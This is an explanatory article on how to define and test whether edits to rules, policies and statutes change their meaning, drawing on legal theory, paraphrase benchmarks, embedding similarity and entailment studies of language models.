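# Whether language models can tell meaning-preserving edits from meaning-changing edits to rules

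## What it means for an edit to change a rule

A rule is a text that sets out what people or machines must, must not or may do. Statutes, contracts, company policies and the standing instructions that a business gives to a chatbot all contain rules. Some revisions to a rule only tidy its language, as when a drafter replaces "shall" with "must", splits a long sentence or spells out an abbreviation. Others change what the rule requires, sometimes by altering a single word. Lawyers and compliance officers have to tell the two apart, and they now hand part of that work to language models. Models compare old and new versions of regulations. They also apply written policies to particular situations, for instance when one model checks whether another acted safely.

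How well models do this is a matter for experiment, but the experiments make little sense without a definition of "changing the rule". Take this clause from an imaginary company policy:

> Staff must not share customer data with third parties unless the customer has agreed in writing.

Here are eight edits to it.

1. Write "are prohibited from sharing" for "must not share". Harmless.
2. Move the exception to the front: "Unless the customer has agreed in writing, staff must not share…" Harmless.
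3. Write "has given written consent" for "has agreed in writing". Harmless on any ordinary reading.
4. Write "should not" for "must not". This changes the rule. An employee with a good reason to go ahead, say a paramedic on the phone asking for a customer's address, now has a defence.
5. Drop "in writing". This changes the rule, because a customer's yes over the phone is now enough.
6. Write "Staff and contractors" for "Staff". This changes the rule for the freelancer who passes on a customer list.
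7. Write "sell customer data to" for "share customer data with". This changes the rule, since staff may now give the data away for nothing.
8. Add "(an email counts as writing)". This one is harder to place. If everyone already took emails to count, the edit does nothing. If nobody was sure, it answers a question that the old text left open.

The size of an edit is a poor guide to whether it changes a rule. Moving the exception rearranges the whole sentence but leaves the rule the same, while replacing "must" with "should" swaps one word and changes the rule. *NitiBench+* (2026), a benchmark of Thai legal questions, provides some evidence from real amendments. It uses 759 questions whose governing sections had since changed, with hand labels for whether each amendment altered the rule that decided the question or only its phrasing. Models were given either the text in force at the relevant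 time or the current text. Where the rule had changed, reading the wrong version made answers worse, and the loss correlated only weakly with the size of the amendment. Rule changes of above-median size lowered scores by 0.54 points on the benchmark's scale, and smaller ones by 0.21.

### Rules as partial functions

A case is a concrete situation together with the evidence available about it, and a verdict is either "complies" or "violates". A rule can then be treated as a partial function *r* that assigns each case at most one verdict, and none where the text leaves the case open. If an employee emails a customer's address to an advertiser without any agreement, the verdict is "violates". If there is a signed letter on file, the verdict for the same email is "complies". If the employee relies on the customer's thumbs-up emoji in a chat window, there may be no verdict, since the clause does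 not define "in writing".

Legal theorists have long used much the same picture. Chiassoni (2022), in *Legal Gaps*, gives an example of a method devised by the legal philosophers Carlos Alchourrón and Eugenio Bulygin. The example has two norms: citizens ought to pay income tax, and farmers ought not to pay it. Citizens who do not farm must pay, and farmers who are not citizens must not. Farming citizens get two contradictory answers, which a function cannot represent, though a single clause seldom produces such a contradiction and a long rulebook may. People who are neither citizens nor farmers get no answer. This is a gap, a point where the function is undefined. *Modelling and Explaining Legal Case-based Reasoners through Classifiers* (2022), a formal treatment of how courts follow precedent, likewise allows three values for an outcome: the plaintiff wins, the defendant wins, or the outcome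 is indeterminate.

How to classify the contractor edit depends on whether the empty cell, a case that the rule never mentions, is open or permitted. Chiassoni points out that this rests on a stipulation about which cases are relevant. If only citizens or farmers count, the gap disappears, because everyone else is outside the reach of the norms. For a prohibition like the clause about customer data, the sensible convention is that conduct plainly outside the text does not violate it. A freelancer who is clearly not "staff" therefore complies with the old clause and violates the new one, so edit 6 is a change. If nobody had been able to tell whether "staff" included agency workers, adding "including agency workers" would have filled a blank instead.

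Now let *r* be the old version of a rule and *r′* the new one.

- The edit is **meaning-preserving** if *r′* gives the same verdict as *r* on every case that *r* settles, and leaves open exactly the cases that *r* left open.
- It is **clarifying** if *r′* agrees with *r* on every case that *r* settles, and also settles at least one case that *r* left open.
- It is **meaning-changing** if there is at least one case that *r* settles one way and *r′* settles the other way. One reversal is enough, whatever else the edit clears up.

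These three kinds do not quite cover every edit, because an edit can also make a clear case unclear. If "in writing" becomes "in a suitable manner", a signed letter still satisfies the rule, but it is now unclear whether a phone call does, which the old text ruled out. This edit neither reverses a verdict nor settles an open case, so a reviewer who looks only for reversed verdicts will miss it.

### Distinguishing cases

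A distinguishing case is one on which the old and new versions give different verdicts. Written as a set:

D(*r*, *r′*) = { *c* : *r* and *r′* both settle *c*, and *r*(*c*) ≠ *r′*(*c*) }

An edit is meaning-changing exactly when this set has something in it.

For rules in a formal language, software can find the cases that two versions of a rule decide differently. The standard example is access-control policies, which govern who may open or alter which files. *Synthesizing Access Control Policies using Large Language Models* (2025) describes a procedure that translates each policy into a logical formula that is true of exactly the requests the policy allows. A solver then looks for a request that one policy allows and the other does not. If none exists, the two policies are the same rule, even if they are worded differently. A related kind of solver can count requests as well as find them.

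The idea goes back at least to Margrave, a tool for comparing versions of such policies that *Verification and Change-Impact Analysis* introduced in 2005. Its manual, *The Margrave Tool for Policy Analysis*, compares two versions of a policy for reviewing conference papers. The tool finds a request that the two versions handle differently, in which a reviewer asks to read a paper that they are assigned to review but have a conflict of interest with. Few reviewers are ever in that situation, but conflict-of-interest rules are written to handle it.

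The set of cases where the two versions differ can therefore be tiny and still matter. Suppose a firm shares customer data ten thousand times a year, and in ten of those cases the customer agreed only by phone. Dropping "in writing" then affects one case in a thousand. Someone who compared the two versions on a hundred random cases would have about a 90% chance of seeing no difference (0.999 to the power of 100 is roughly 0.90). Yet those ten cases are the most likely to end in a dispute, with the customer denying the conversation and no written record to settle it.

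No one can list every possible case under an English clause. *A Rigorous Framework for Specification, Analysis and Enforcement of Access Control Policies* (2016) defines a policy as complete if it never returns "not applicable" for a request, and ordinary prose rarely comes near that standard. A single case that the two versions decide differently proves that an edit changes the rule. But judging an edit harmless always depends on a reading of the words, because however many cases the versions agree on, they may differ on another.

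### Six dimensions of change

For *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, Weng, Feng and Xie (2026) needed pairs of safety policies that differed only in wording, so they had annotators compare each pair on six dimensions. The table applies the same six dimensions to the customer-data clause.

| Dimension | What has to stay the same | An edit that alters it | A case that brings out the difference |
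|---|---|---|---|
| Force | The strength of "must", "should" or "may" | "should not share" | An employee shares data in an emergency |
| Scope | The conduct that the rule covers | "customers' financial data" | An employee passes on a home address |
| Exceptions | The exceptions and what triggers them | "…or a court has ordered it" | An employee obeys a court order |
| Burden of proof | Who has to justify themselves | "unless the employee can show that the customer has agreed in writing" | The customer signed, but the letter is lost |
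| Default | The verdict when the facts are uncertain | "If in doubt, assume that the customer has not agreed" | The customer's letter supports two readings |
| Threshold | How serious conduct must be to break the rule | "must not share significant amounts of customer data" | An employee gives out one phone number |

A case has to include the evidence as well as the facts, because otherwise an edit that changes the burden of proof or the default would count as meaning-preserving. On the facts alone, the customer either agreed in writing or did not, the clause settles the matter both ways, and a new sentence about doubtful cases would not change any outcome. But people who enforce rules work from files and testimony, and they have to decide something even when these are inconclusive. Chiassoni's survey distinguishes two sources of doubt. In a gap of knowledge, such as the lost letter, nobody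 can establish the facts, and legal systems usually respond with presumptions and default rules. In a gap of recognition, such as the thumbs-up emoji, everybody knows the facts, but a vague term neither clearly covers nor clearly excludes them.

Whether adding a burden of proof clarifies the clause or changes it depends on the default that applied before. Many legal systems follow the maxim that the accused goes free if the accuser proves nothing. Under that presumption, the employee with the lost letter complied under the old clause but violates the new one, so the edit changes the rule. In an office with no such convention, the old clause left the case open, so the same edit only clarifies it.

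Weng and colleagues had three annotators rate each of the six dimensions as preserved, weakened or broken, and counted a pair as equivalent only if all three marked all six as preserved. That standard is demanding, but it still depends on judgment. One of their examples of an equivalent rewrite changes a ban on sharing private information without "verified authorization" into a ban on disclosing confidential data without "confirmed consent". A lawyer might object, because a court can authorize a disclosure to which the person never consented.

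Real edits also tend to change several dimensions of a rule at once. The same study pairs strict and lenient policies that are meant to differ only in their threshold. The strict policy treats any sharing of user data as unsafe unless the user explicitly authorized that exact recipient. The lenient policy treats sharing as unsafe if there is clear evidence that the user did not authorize the recipient, or if the disclosure does significant harm. The two policies therefore differ in their burden of proof as well as their threshold. They also differ in their default, because the judge must answer "unsafe" when in doubt under the strict policy but lean towards "safe" under the lenient one.

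### The compliance test

Labelling thousands of amendments requires a quicker test than six ratings. *RegTrack* (Yu, Li and Ostarek, 2026), a set of labelled amendments to EU regulations, classes an edit as a modification if a manufacturer must change its behaviour or reporting because of it, and as a rewording if the manufacturer can carry on exactly as before.

Other fields use similar tests to look for a case in which the old and new texts give different results, without listing every case. In *Who Gets Heeded?*, Fan and Yao (2026) compared proposed and final US environmental rules by considering whether a regulated party would comply differently under the final text. For clinical trial eligibility criteria, the annotation rules in *AMEND++* (2026) count an edit as an amendment if, among other things, it changes a numeric threshold or the affected population, but not if it only swaps synonyms,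 reorders text or expands abbreviations.

People can apply such a test consistently. Fan and Yao independently coded the same 150 pairs of provisions and disagreed on six. Their Cohen's kappa for distinguishing editorial from substantive edits was 0.816, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. They had written the coding rules themselves, so other coders might agree somewhat less.

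Taken literally, though, the EU version of the test treats every relaxation of a rule as a rewording. If "in writing" is deleted from the customer-data clause, a firm can keep collecting signatures, so the edit doesn't oblige it to change anything. Fan and Yao's phrasing works better here, because a firm that no longer needs signatures probably would behave differently. The safest approach is to name both tightening and loosening explicitly. *DOCKET* (2026), a benchmark on US rulemaking, does this by giving them separate labels among its 14 types of change.

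Edits that affect only courts pose a different problem for the compliance test. Suppose a new sentence sends disputes about the clause to a different court. Staff and firms carry on as before, so the test classifies the edit as a rewording, even though judges now have a new obligation. *DOCKET* also tells its classifier to attend to regulated parties and not to the agency, but it has separate labels for changes in the agency's own obligations, stronger enforcement and weaker enforcement. The definition by cases needs no special provision for such edits, because a judge's conduct can be a case just as an employee's can. A judge who hears the dispute in the old court was acting correctly before the edit and is acting wrongly after it.

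An edit can change a rule even if it affects only firms that do not exist yet or that the rule does not yet reach. If a company employs no contractors, adding "and contractors" requires nothing new of it today, but the rule has still changed, because the definition covers possible cases, including next year's. In an example from *RegTrack*, an amendment to a provision on emission allowances added shipping companies to the operators for whose obligations member states must recognise one another's allowances. No manufacturer had to change anything, but Yu and colleagues rightly label the amendment a change of meaning, because it widened the provision's scope. In practice, then, their labels follow a broader test than the wording about manufacturers. An edit changes the meaning if anyone whom the rule addresses, now or later, could comply under one version and violate the other.

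### Judging an edit and applying a rule

Experiments on language models measure two abilities that are easy to confuse. To test whether a model can judge an edit, they give it both versions of a rule and ask whether the difference matters. To test whether it can apply a rule, they give it one version and a case, and ask for a verdict. A model could correctly state that dropping "in writing" loosens the clause, but still answer "violates" when given the new clause and a customer who agreed by phone. Another model could get every case right under both versions without being able to identify what had changed.

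A model can misjudge an edit in two ways, and which is worse depends on the job. A false alarm treats a harmless edit as a change, as when a model flags "are prohibited from sharing". False alarms take up reviewers' time, and reviewers who see enough of them stop reading the warnings. A miss treats a real change, such as "should not", as harmless, so people act on a rule that no longer exists.

Overall accuracy hides both kinds of error. Of 3,892 provisions that Yu and colleagues matched across versions, 266 changed in meaning. A program that always answered "no change of meaning" would be right on 93% of them but miss every change. Of the 347 provisions whose text changed at all, the same 266, or 77%, changed in meaning, so a program that always answered "change" would seem fairly accurate. Legislators usually amend a provision because they want to change what it means.

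The amount of text that changes between versions also varies widely. *VersionRAG* (2025) describes two successive versions of a UK statute, each about 105 kilobytes long, whose enacted text differs in only one paragraph. This is an extreme case, because successive versions in its collection are often years apart and the median pair differs in 21.4% of its lines. An accuracy figure is therefore hard to interpret unless the mix of edits tested is also reported.

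Researchers get around this with precision and recall. Precision is the share of flagged items that really are changes, recall is the share of real changes that the system flags, and the F1 score combines them:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Fan and Yao sorted edits with a program that measures how similar two texts are, then checked the results against their own classifications. When the program reported a substantive change, it was right 94% of the time, but it found only about half of the substantive changes, which gives an F1 of roughly 0.67. Macro-F1 is the plain average of the F1 scores for each class, so a rare class counts as much as a common one. A program that always answers "no change of meaning" scores 0.96 on the unchanged provisions and 0 on the changed ones, for a macro-F1 of 0.48.

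Some experiments treat the question as one of entailment, or whether one text follows from another. For prohibitions, the new version follows from the old if everyone who obeys the old version also obeys the new one. When an edit drops "in writing", the new version follows from the old, but the old does not follow from the new, because someone who relies on a phone call obeys the new clause and breaks the old. When an edit adds contractors, only the old version follows from the new. Entailment in just one direction therefore shows that the edit loosened or tightened the rule, while entailment in both directions is a standard test for sameness of meaning.

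Tests of application hold the case fixed, edit the rule and count flips, which are reversals of the model's verdict. A harmless edit should cause no flips (invariance), while a real change should move the verdicts on the distinguishing cases in the right direction (sensitivity). Some flips are noise, however, because models can answer the same prompt differently on different runs, at a rate called jitter. When Weng and colleagues reran identical prompts with the randomness setting at zero, one small commercial model still gave different verdicts in 6.8% of the paired runs. They therefore subtract jitter from the flip rate, so if 8% of verdicts flip after a rewording and jitter is 6%, only two percentage points are attributed to the rewording. They also insist on testing invariance and sensitivity together, since a model that ignored the policy altogether would pass a test of invariance.

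## Paraphrase: similar wording and the same meaning are different things

Computational linguists tested programs on reworded sentences long before anyone tested them on edited rules, and they call a harmless rewording a "paraphrase". *Language Modeling and Understanding Through Paraphrase Generation and Detection*, a doctoral thesis by Wahle (2025), defines paraphrases as two pieces of language that have the same meaning, though their words and structure may differ. This definition also describes a meaning-preserving edit, but in practice "paraphrase" is used more loosely. Wahle counts "My chihuahua is sick" and "My dog is sick" as roughly equivalent in many settings, because the listener knows which animal the speaker means. But replacing "dog" with "chihuahua" in a lease that lets tenants keep a dog would change the rule, because it would no longer let them keep a Great Dane.

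Benchmark makers mostly let their raters decide what counts as a paraphrase. For *PAWS*, a well-known test, Zhang, Baldridge and He (2019) had five people label each pair of sentences as paraphrases or not, at about 24 seconds a label. In one pair labeled as paraphrases, a man called Katz moves to "New York City" in one sentence and to "New York" in the other. The difference wouldn't matter to readers of a biography, but replacing "New York City" with "New York" in a tax rule would extend a city tax to people in Buffalo.

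The looseness arises because a sentence in a news story describes one event, and the reader fills in the rest from context. A rule has to apply correctly in situations its drafter never thought of, so two sentences can describe the same event equally well and still make different rules.

### PAWS and the word-overlap shortcut

Before PAWS, a program could do well on paraphrase tests by counting shared words. In Quora Question Pairs, a set of 400,000 question pairs from the website Quora, most of the non-paraphrases were questions on related topics, and few of these had many words in common. Of the thousand or so pairs with exactly the same words, 80% were paraphrases. A crude model that compared the words and two-word phrases in each question scored 83.2%, while BERT, then among the best language models, scored 90.5%.

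Zhang and colleagues removed the shortcut by building pairs in which both sentences have nearly the same words. One program swapped words of the same kind, such as two place names or two adjectives, and kept the result only if a language model rated it as fluent English. Another translated sentences into German and back, which often changes the word order but seldom the sense. People then corrected the swapped sentences and labelled the pairs. A typical swap gives:

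> Can a bad person become good?
>
> Can a good person become bad?

The equivalent for a rule would be changing "The landlord must give the tenant notice" to "The tenant must give the landlord notice". The words are the same, but the duty moves from the landlord to the tenant.

After training on the Quora pairs alone, BERT scored 33.5% on the part of PAWS that uses Quora questions. About 31% of those pairs are paraphrases, so a program that answered "paraphrase" every time would have done almost as well. Adding some 12,000 PAWS pairs to its training data raised BERT's score to 85.0% without lowering its Quora score. The same extra training raised the word-counting model only from 29.0% to 30.0%, because that model had almost no way to represent who does what to whom. The 85.0% slightly overstates BERT's ability, since a program that always answered "not a paraphrase" would score about 69%.

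These scores are old, and published PAWS scores for the leading models of 2025 and 2026 are hard to find. The nearest recent evidence is indirect. *Scale, Drivers, and Limits of Representational Alignment Across Large Language Models* (2026) measured how similarly different models represent the same sentences internally. The similarity was 0.47 when both models received the intact sentence, 0.44 when one received a paraphrase, and 0.22 when one received the same words in scrambled order. In the models' first layer, scrambled sentences matched the originals better than paraphrases did, but in deeper layers the paraphrases matched better. So these models represent much more than a set of words. But a PAWS swap may well be harder to notice than scrambling, because it produces good English, whereas a scrambled sentence is usually gibberish.

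PAWS also cannot show whether a model recognises a faithful rewrite in completely different words, because all its pairs share most of their words. *Improving Paraphrase Detection with the Adversarial Paraphrasing Task* (2021) sought such rewrites, and criticised PAWS for not explicitly considering what can be inferred from each sentence. *PARAPHRASUS* (2024) combined pairs from ten domains and found no model that did well on all of them. With Llama 3, an open model from Meta, the best prompt asked whether the two sentences were paraphrases, and its error rate still averaged 20.9%. Some paraphrases that only put a verb into the passive were misjudged under every prompt. The same mistake with a rule would mean treating "Customer data must not be shared by staff" as a change in meaning from "Staff must not share customer data". Llama 3 is several generations old, so its error rate is weak evidence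 about current models.

### Naming the operation

A yes-or-no judgment of whether two sentences are paraphrases does not show which change the model detected. Wahle therefore proposes typed paraphrase, in which the model must also identify the operation that turned one sentence into the other and where in the text it occurred. Possible operations include changing the word order, replacing a word with a synonym, and adding or deleting words.

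Names like these would help a reviewer of rules, but the reviewer could not tell from the name alone whether an edit is harmless. The table shows a harmless and a harmful form of four operations, each applied to the clause about customer data ("Staff must not share customer data with third parties unless the customer has agreed in writing").

| Operation | Keeps the rule | Changes the rule |
|---|---|---|
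| Reordering | "Unless the customer has agreed in writing, staff must not share…" | "Third parties must not share customer data with staff…" |
| Near-synonym | "must not disclose customer data to" | "must not share customer records with" |
| Addition or deletion | "with any third parties" | "unless the customer has agreed" |
| Active to passive | "Customer data must not be shared by staff…" | "Customer data must not be shared…" |

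The change to "records" lets an employee repeat an address from memory. The last edit drops "by staff", which extends the ban to everyone, including freelancers, even though the edit looks purely grammatical.

In experiments that Wahle and co-authors published in 2023, models were good at judging whether one text paraphrased another but struggled to recognise specific operations. Training on the operations also made models better at ordinary paraphrase tasks, including spotting duplicate questions on Quora, which suggests that they had lacked some useful knowledge. In a related study, ChatGPT carried out one named operation at a time, and 15 annotators checked the results. It succeeded 82% of the time at changing the order, but only 46% of the time at derivational changes (such as turning "agree" into "agreement"). Those percentages measure success at producing an operation on request, which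 is a different skill from spotting one in somebody else's edit. Both studies used models that are now old.

### Why similarity scores miss changes of scope

Much software never puts the question to a language model at all. It computes a similarity score and accepts any rewrite that scores above a threshold, because this is cheap and fast. There are two common kinds of score. A word-set measure such as Jaccard similarity divides the number of words that two texts share by the number of different words in both together:

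J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

The customer-data clause has 15 different words. Replacing "must" with "should" leaves 14 shared words out of 16, for a score of 0.88. A faithful rewrite, "Without written consent from the customer, employees are forbidden to pass customer data to outsiders," shares three words out of 25 with the original and scores 0.12. No threshold on this score can accept the faithful rewrite and reject the weakened rule. The landlord and tenant example scores 1 because both versions use the same words.

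Sentence embeddings are meant to do better. An embedding model turns each sentence into a long list of numbers, a vector, and the software compares two vectors by the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 when they point the same way. *Training for Compositional Sensitivity Reduces Dense Retrieval Generalization* (2026) writes the usual test as: accept if cos(e(q), e(c)) ≥ τ, where e(q) and e(c) are the two vectors and τ is the threshold. It goes wrong in stages:

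1. Training pulls together sentences on the same topic with the same stance, however they are worded.
2. An edit to the scope of a rule keeps the topic, the stance and nearly all the words, so the vector hardly moves.
3. A thorough but faithful rewrite replaces most of the words, and since no embedding ignores wording completely, the vector moves further.
4. The cosine reduces all these differences to one number, which cannot show whether the vector moved because of a new quantifier or a new turn of phrase.
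5. A threshold loose enough to accept the faithful rewrite therefore accepts the change of scope too.

In an example from *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026), changing a sentence about funding from "may be available" to "may very well be available" gave a cosine similarity of 0.96, while negating one of the sentences gave 0.98. Similarity also stayed high in *From 'May' to 'Is'* (2026), where language models made sentences less certain, for instance by replacing "is" with "may". The median cosine similarity between the old and new sentences was close to 1.

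Embeddings can represent negation, but the amount of rewording affects them more. *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals* (2026) compared sentences that reversed an original with sentences that faithfully restated it. Reversals had a word overlap of about 0.72 with the original, compared with about 0.06 for restatements, and the reversal moved the embedding less in all 180 comparisons. When the experiment controlled for word overlap, the reversal moved the embedding more in 29 of 36 comparisons. Controlling for overlap doesn't help someone checking real edits, however, because people who change a rule often alter one word, while people who modernise its language alter dozens.

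Changes of scope may be harder still, judging by *Certifiable Semantic Agreement Among LLM Agents* (Xu and Ounis, 2026). Committees of language models checked claims about the climate, with each model giving a verdict and its reasons. For each committee, Xu and Ounis stored only a kind of average of the embeddings of those answers. An auditor who never saw the answers then received a statement of what the committee concluded and why, and measured how far the statement's embedding was from the stored average. There were 150 faithful statements and 200 corrupted ones. All the corrupted statements kept the committee's verdict and the evidence it cited, but half replaced the reasoning and half shifted the scope, for example by widening a quantifier or a time range.

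The auditor's AUROC was 0.770 for replaced reasoning and 0.617 for shifted scope. AUROC is the probability that the auditor scores a randomly chosen corrupted statement as more suspicious than a randomly chosen faithful one, so guessing would give 0.5. At a threshold that wrongly flagged 5% of faithful statements, the auditor caught 29% of the replaced reasoning and 10% of the scope shifts. These results are evidence about embeddings, not about how well a current language model would spot a change of scope, because no language model read two texts and compared them.

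Xu and Ounis explain the gap by noting that a scope shift has the same form as a faithful paraphrase, since both give the same verdict and evidence in different words. That is plausible, but some of the gap may also exist because the scope shifts were smaller changes. A separate language model scored how badly each statement went beyond its evidence, and it rated the scope shifts as less serious than the replaced reasoning.

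Word counting did better in another experiment in their paper, where they had all the committee's texts and scored each one by how far its vocabulary departed from the words that most of the other members used. This caught scope shifts with an AUROC of 0.87 to 0.90, against 0.62 to 0.63 for embedding distance. GPT-4o, judging on a much smaller sample whether the evidence supported each text, scored 0.78 to 0.81. The word measure probably worked because models answering the same question tend to choose the same words, so an extra qualifier in one text stands out. In the audit, where the faithful paraphrases deliberately avoided the original wording, as plain-English rewrites of rules also do, the best word-set measure scored only 0.642 across both kinds of corruption.

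### Paraphrases certified by models and by people

Studies of robustness reword questions and count how often a model's answer changes. They need thousands of paraphrases that preserve the meaning, and few can afford to pay people to write them. *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) used GPT-4o mini to paraphrase 53,966 questions because doing it all by hand was not feasible. *Eliciting Intrinsic Hallucinations in LLMs via Semantically Equivalent Adversarial Attacks* (2026) defines equivalence more strictly than most, accepting a rewrite only if, among other things, the original and reworded questions entail each other, but it still relies on a model to check this.

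Using a model to certify paraphrases relies on the ability being tested, which is recognising a change of meaning. Suppose the certifying model accepts "should not" as a paraphrase of "must not". A second model, given the edited rule, correctly stops condemning the paramedic's helper who gave out an address in an emergency. The study then counts the changed verdict as evidence of brittleness, even though the second model responded correctly to the edit. A certifier can also be too strict. If it rejects every unfamiliar phrasing, only easy paraphrases remain in the test, and models look more robust than they are.

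Navarro Carranza (2025), in *LLMs Show Surface-Form Brittleness Under Paraphrase Stress Tests*, found that two small models lost 6 to 10 percentage points of accuracy on school science questions when the questions were reworded. The automatic checks on the paraphrases covered only form, such as whether a paraphrase differed from the original and reached a minimum length. Manual inspection showed that some paraphrases had added or lost information, so an unknown part of the drop is due to the paraphraser rather than the tested models.

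Adding a second model to certify edits helps less than one might hope. In *Decodability Is Not Validity* (2026), two models judged edits that included simple synonym swaps. One accepted 88% to 97% of the control edits and the other only 44% to 72%, and their agreement was low to moderate (kappa 0.06 to 0.55). The paper calls acceptance by both "a filter, not verified correctness", which seems right. Even when two models agree, they can both be making the same mistake.

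A good example of certification by model is perturber, a service that makes small changes to text for robustness studies. Its 68 types of change range from doubled spaces to full paraphrases. Tran (2026), in *perturber*, had the model Llama-3.3-70B judge 313 pairs of original and altered text. The model judged the meaning to be the same in 67% of pairs where the change was meant to preserve it, and in 15% of control pairs where the change was meant to alter it. It judged that layout changes and padding preserved the meaning every time. Tran also measured how many characters each edit changed, to check that the model was not just approving near-identical texts. This check is sensible, but it can't show whether an edit preserved the meaning, because it measures only the change in wording.

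The judge can evidently tell large changes from cosmetic ones. The evidence is too limited to conclude much more, because all 313 pairs come from six inputs and no person checked the verdicts. At least one verdict looks doubtful. The judge passed a rewrite of "What is the capital of France" that begins "Why did the capital of France". The printed example breaks off there, but a question that begins this way is unlikely to have the same answer.

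*Binding Paraphrased Instructions to Encountered Objects in sLLM Agents under Partial Observability* (Kim, Song and colleagues, 2026) used human annotators to check whether paraphrased instructions kept their meaning. The instructions were for software agents that do chores in a simulated house, such as putting a book on a side table. A language model wrote the paraphrases, and a filter that also used a language model screened them. Three annotators then independently judged a sample of 328 pairs, without being told which answer would favour the benchmark. A majority found the task unchanged in 324 pairs. The researchers then reviewed all 39 split votes and counted nine of those pairs as failures, eight because the reference was ambiguous and one as a borderline case. That left 319 equivalent pairs, or 97.3%. The nine failures all came from odd word choices, such as "love apple" for a tomato,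 and the researchers deliberately kept them in the benchmark.

Kim and colleagues found so few faulty pairs that they can rule out bad paraphrases as the main cause of a drop in performance, which Tran's data would not allow. One of their agents succeeded 89.2% of the time when the instruction kept the original names of objects and 12.1% when it used synonyms. Such synonyms appear in about a third of the benchmark. Even if all nine faulty pairs fell in that third of the sample, they would make up only about 8% of it, far too few to explain the drop. The annotators were volunteers from the researchers' own group, and outside annotators might reject more pairs, but they would have to reject most of the synonyms for that to change.

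These annotators, though, judged whether two instructions set the same task in a particular house, where they could look up which object each phrase referred to. By that standard, "put a hardcover book in the accent side table" is an acceptable paraphrase of "put a book in sidetable", and so are "may I get a book moved into the sidetable?" and the hint that the table "is currently missing a book". None of the nine failures involved a hint or a request for permission. As rules, these sentences have little in common, because the first paraphrase covers only hardcovers, the second asks for permission and the third imposes no duty. A figure like 97.3% therefore doesn't carry over to statutes or policies. For those, people have to judge the properties of a rule that an edit can change, as Weng and colleagues' annotators did when they rated force, scope and exceptions separately.

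## Entailment: does each version follow from the other?

A paraphrase judgment is a single yes or no, so it can show a reviewer that an edit changed the customer-data clause but not whether the clause became stricter or looser. To find that out, the reviewer can use entailment to check whether the new version follows from the old and whether the old version follows from the new.

### Stricter, looser or neither

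Write C(*r*) for all the conduct that complies with a rule *r*. The new version *r′* is at least as strict as the old one if everyone who complies with the new version also complies with the old:

C(*r′*) ⊆ C(*r*)

Adding contractors to the customer-data clause tightens the rule, because the old version follows from the new one but not the reverse. Dropping "in writing" loosens the rule, because only the new version follows from the other. If one edit does both, neither version follows from the other. The clause is then stricter about contractors but no longer requires writing, so it can't be called tighter or looser overall.

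Two versions of a rule mean the same thing only if each follows from the other. A program that checks only one direction will approve a whole class of edits that change the meaning. For example, if it checks only whether the new version follows from the old, it will approve every edit that loosens the rule.

Checking both inclusions can still miss an edit that blurs a rule, such as replacing "in writing" with "in a suitable manner". A phone call is then no longer a clear violation, but the set of clearly compliant conduct may stay the same. To catch such edits, a reviewer has to compare the clear violations too, and treat the versions as the same only if both sets match.

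### Why the direction reverses

In most sentences, it is safe to replace a word with a more general one. If an employee emailed an advertiser, then the employee emailed a company. In a ban, it is safe to replace a word with a more specific one. "Must not email a company" implies "must not email an advertiser", but a ban on emailing advertisers does not cover other companies. Linguists call such contexts downward monotone. *Computational Explanations of Semantic Universals* (2026) defines the term for quantifiers such as "few": if the quantifier holds of sets A and B, it also holds of A and any subset of B. So if few employees emailed a company, few emailed an advertiser.

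The customer-data clause contains both directions. Let S mean that an employee shares customer data with a third party, and A that the customer has agreed in writing. The employee complies when the following is true:

(not S) or A

Widening S leaves fewer ways to comply, while widening A leaves more. The table shows how the same kind of edit can have opposite effects.

| Old wording | Edit | Effect |
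|---|---|---|
| "Staff must not share customer data with third parties" | "commercial third parties" | Looser: staff may give the data to a charity |
| "Staff may share customer data with third parties", as an exception to a general ban | "commercial third parties" | Stricter: the charity is no longer covered |
| "Staff must report leaks to a manager" | "a senior manager" | Stricter: telling a team leader is no longer enough |
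| "…must not share… unless the customer has agreed in writing" | "…or a court has ordered it" | Looser: the exception is wider |
| "Staff may share customer data unless the customer has objected", as an exception to a general ban | "objected or failed to reply" | Stricter: the exception is wider, but it limits a permission |

Nobody can break a permission that stands alone, so for permissions C(*r*) has to describe the whole rulebook, including the ban that the permission lifts.

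Reversals are not confined to obvious negatives. *Selection Shapes the Boundary* (2026), a study of how people label entailments, cites earlier work by the linguist Bill MacCartney that found them "surprisingly widespread", for example in if-clauses and superlatives. Rules are full of such contexts, and a one-word edit can move a phrase in or out of them:

- "Staff may share customer data only if the customer has agreed in writing" forbids sharing without agreement. Without "only", the sentence permits sharing with agreement and no longer forbids anything.
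- "Staff must not share any customer records" becomes far weaker with "all" in place of "any", since an employee who holds back one record now complies.
- "Staff are required not to share customer data" is a ban, but "Staff are not required to share customer data" leaves the choice to them.

"And" and "or" also reverse. Suppose the clause has a second condition, approval by the firm's data protection officer. For an employee who shares data, the verdicts are:

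| Customer agreed in writing | Officer approved | "unless the customer has agreed **and** the officer has approved" | "unless the customer has agreed **or** the officer has approved" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Complies | Complies |
| Yes | No | Violates | Complies |
| No | Yes | Violates | Complies |
| No | No | Violates | Violates |

The two versions give different results in the two middle rows, and the "or" version is looser in both. In a list of forbidden acts, "or" makes the rule stricter. "Must not copy or share the file" bans each act, whereas "must not copy and share the file", read literally, bans only doing both. Drafters do not always mean "and" literally, and courts have had to decide what it means in such lists.

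Rules with "or" also show that compliance can differ from what people would say follows. Everyone who obeys "You must post the letter" also obeys "You must post the letter or burn it", so the second rule is looser. Yet most people would be reluctant to say that it follows from the first, a problem philosophers call Ross's paradox. Ozeki, Ando and colleagues (2025), in *Normative Reasoning in Large Language Models*, counted the inference as invalid, in line with ordinary intuition, and found that models tended to accept it. The models' answer is the useful one for checking edits because it matches compliance, but it is safer to ask about compliance directly than to ask whether one text "follows" from another.

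Ozeki and colleagues tested 11 such patterns on five models, all from 2024. The best, GPT-4o, got 84% right with no examples in the prompt and 97% with one example per pattern. Without examples, it scored 94% on sentences that fitted common sense but 72% on sentences that contradicted it, such as "It is not obligatory to care for your children." Models may therefore be less reliable on rules that depart from common sense.

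### "Not", "never" and "in-"

In *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026) tested whether models respond to negation at all. They took questions such as "What is the capital of Spain?" from six benchmarks and inserted "not", "n't", "never" or "by no means". When a model had answered the original question correctly, it gave the same answer to the negated one in 37% to 71% of cases, depending on the model. Claude Sonnet 5 repeated its answer about 40% of the time and GPT-5.6 Luna 52%.

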